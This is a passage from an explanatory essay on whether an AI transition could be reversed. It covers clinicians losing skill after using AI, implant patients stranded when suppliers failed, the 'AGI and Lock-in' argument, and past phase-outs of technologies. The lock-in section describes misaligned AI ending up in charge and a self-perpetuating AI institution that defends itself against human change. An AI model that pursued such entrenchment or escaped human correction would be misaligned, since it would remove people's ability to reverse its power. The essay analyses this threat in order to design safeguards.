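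Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. The fall remained after they adjusted for patients' age and sex. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone caused it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Budzyń study.

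The Norwegian doctors showed no significant loss after they stopped using the AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. The Norwegian result is encouraging, but it cannot rule out a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase, and they had also had two years to improve with ordinary practice.

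Both studies concern doctors who learned the job before AI arrived. Even the less experienced Norwegians had done at least 100 colonoscopies without it. A permanent loss is more likely among doctors who train with AI from their first day, and neither study included any.

### When the supplier fails

Some people have already lost a device that had become part of their lives. Rita Leggett, an Australian with epilepsy, had a brain implant made by the company NeuroVista that warned her of seizures. According to the magazine article *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*, she lived happily with it for three years. In 2013 NeuroVista ran out of money, and her neurologist told her the device would have to be removed.

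In *How I became myself after merging with a computer*, Gilbert, Ienca and Cook (2023) report on interviews conducted over six years with a patient who had a seizure-predicting implant. The patient felt more capable and more continuous as a person with the device. Its surgical removal restored the patient's earlier physical condition but not their earlier state of mind, and the patient reported lasting trauma. The researchers ask whether such cases raise human rights issues.

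Other patients may be glad to have a device removed. For *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2017), Gilbert, Cook and colleagues interviewed six people from the first trial of such implants. The devices could strengthen a patient's sense of self and control, but could also cause severe distress and a feeling of lost control. Six people are too few to show how common either reaction is.

Users of the Argus II, a retinal implant that gave blind people crude sight, had the opposite problem from Leggett's. Its maker, the Californian company Second Sight, stopped producing it in 2019 and laid off most of its staff in 2020. More than 350 people had received the implant, and they could no longer count on repairs or spare parts. The implants stayed in their eyes, and removing one required another operation.

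In both cases a company's finances determined what happened inside patients' bodies. Neither group of patients had merged with AI in Kurzweil's sense, but someone whose memory or reasoning ran partly on a company's servers would lose much more if the company closed, and might be less able to object afterwards.

### Lock-in

Lost skills, missing equipment and failed suppliers still leave a determined society some way back, however slow. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, ask whether AI could close every way back. They argue that AGI would make it technically feasible to build an institution that pursues a fixed set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They do not claim that anyone is likely to build one. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. The argument has three steps:

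1. The institution can preserve its goals exactly. The authors of the Bible left no record of what they would have thought about most modern dilemmas, but a stored mind could answer new questions for as long as its copies lasted.
2. It can keep acting on those goals. AI systems would do all its work, and it could regularly reset them to their original state so that experience did not change their aims.
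3. It can defend itself. If it starts with unchallenged military and economic power, it can watch for rivals and stop them early, and copies stored all over the planet would survive any local disaster.

The first step relies on error correction, which in its simplest form means keeping several copies and using the version that most of them share. If each copy has a 1% chance of having a particular error, independently of the others, the majority of three copies will be wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001%. Each added pair of copies reduces the risk by a similar factor.

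Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that what brought down past regimes might not bring down future ones. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years, but a world government would have no foreign enemies. Automated forces, unlike soldiers, would not change sides in a revolution. Human leaders die and their successors have other ideas, but an AI system need not age. Aging may matter less than it seems, since one analysis they cite suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

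The second step is the weakest, as the paper admits, because it assumes that engineers have solved alignment, which nobody yet knows how to do. Majority voting does not solve it, because copies that all misunderstand the founders' wishes in the same way will agree with one another. People could still lose control permanently if alignment remains unsolved, since Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect misaligned systems to end up in charge if engineers keep building more capable AI anyway.

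The third step explains how dominance could be kept, but assumes that it has already been achieved. Somebody would first have to defeat the other great powers or persuade most of them to join. That looks hard today, although the paper suggests that AI could make it easier, because rivals could jointly design a system to enforce a compromise that none of them could later break.

An arrangement could last a million years without anyone planning that at the start. A government might first want a few decades of stability, especially if AI had made the world change alarmingly fast, and then extend the arrangement because it had already done most of the work. The paper adds that even a small constant risk builds up. A 0.1% chance each year of entering a permanently stable state would become a 63% chance over a thousand years. The yearly chance may not be constant, though, and people who saw the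 danger might reduce it.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in by how predictable the future has become, so a society can be locked in even if its people could change course tomorrow, as long as they almost certainly never will. This covers Ruth's case, which a test of realistic means would miss because she has the means to change course but doesn't want to. It also covers a society that has thought for centuries about how to live and is content with its answer. Some lock-in might therefore be welcome, such as a permanent guarantee of basic rights. The paper suggests institutions that resist every source of change except a few that people have endorsed, such as democratic votes.

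### Technologies that societies gave up

Societies have sometimes turned back from a technology. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite an example from the writer Jared Diamond: Japan almost completely suppressed the use of guns while it was largely isolated from the rest of the world. Historians have since shown that many farmers kept guns to drive off animals, so Japan restricted guns more than it abandoned them. The government could do this because no foreign army threatened it. When an American fleet arrived in 1853, Japan began to rearm.

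Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, are a better example because countries gave them up together. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, and governments agreed in 1987, in the Montreal Protocol, to cut production. By then the gases were in use all over the world, and Collingridge expected change to be hardest at that late stage. The cuts were possible partly because a few companies made most of the gases and could develop substitutes. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside, so refusing to join brought little advantage. Richer countries later helped pay poorer countries' costs, and regular scientific reviews led governments to tighten the limits. Even so, the ozone layer over Antarctica will probably not recover until after the middle of this century.

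The 1972 convention banning biological weapons included no system for checking compliance, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing.

AI would be harder to phase out than CFCs were. People who bought refrigerators did not care which gas kept their food cold, so another gas could replace CFCs. For much of the work AI does, the obvious substitute is a trained person, and the supply of trained people shrinks as AI spreads. Software is also easier to hide than a chemical plant, although the largest AI systems need data centres that inspectors could find.

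As in the Japanese example, a society finds it easiest to give up a useful technology when it has no rivals, but the absence of rivals would also let a dominant institution last. An agreement among all countries to restrict AI would need enough power to stop cheating while leaving its members able to end it.

### What the safeguards would protect

The proposed safeguards address different mechanisms, and none covers them all. Regular practice without AI is meant to prevent lost skills. But the Polish doctors were already doing nearly half their examinations without AI when their results fell. If the AI caused the fall, practice without it is not enough on its own. Budzyń and colleagues suggest studying "cognitive forcing", such as making a doctor commit to a judgement before she sees the AI's. Hospitals would also have to measure results across many doctors, because one doctor's rate could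 easily change by six points through chance if she did 100 examinations in each period.

Regularly testing a fallback protects against dismantling the alternatives to an AI system and becoming dependent on its supplier. A water company that runs without its AI for one weekend a year will find out whether the manual controls still work and whether staff still know how to use them. The test is worth little if the fallback relies on the same data centre as the AI, or if the company picks a weekend when demand is low and brings back retired staff to help.

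Staged adoption with review dates is an answer to the Collingridge dilemma, because it forces a decision while the old system is still running. The date matters a great deal. In the model without retraining, capacity is at 66 in year five, and a review in year ten would come too late. A rule against dismantling the old system before the review would help more than the review itself, but the organisation would have to pay for both systems until then.

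Companies that make implants could guarantee support or removal by paying into a fund before the first operation. Patients should be able to choose which they get, since Leggett did not want to lose her device and a distressed patient might want hers removed. Another firm would also need the designs and software to take over support. Such a guarantee would make trials more expensive and might stop some small companies from running them, which would harm patients who have no other treatment.

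UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for protection of mental privacy and freedom of thought, and it warns against non-medical use in children and against using the technology to monitor employees. These provisions are relevant mainly to the risk that people's values will change, because a company or government that can read and influence what people think could also weaken their wish to reverse the transition. The recommendation does not bind governments, so its effect depends on the laws they pass.

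Sienicki and Sienicki point out that such safeguards can prevent permanent catastrophes and still raise the share of catastrophes that are permanent. Suppose that, of 100 possible catastrophes, 90 would be recoverable and 10 permanent, and that a safeguard prevents 80 of the recoverable ones and 2 of the permanent ones. The permanent share rises from 10% to 44%, which looks like a failure, even though the number of permanent catastrophes falls from 10 to 8.

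Retraining and fallbacks do little to limit competition between countries. That requires an agreement with inspections and a penalty for countries that stay outside it, as with CFCs. Retraining and fallbacks do even less against an institution that can enforce its own survival. The most direct protection against such an institution is to limit in advance how long any AI system may hold power over police, armies or elections, and to require a new vote to extend that power. The limit would work only while people still controlled enough of the police and army to enforce it.
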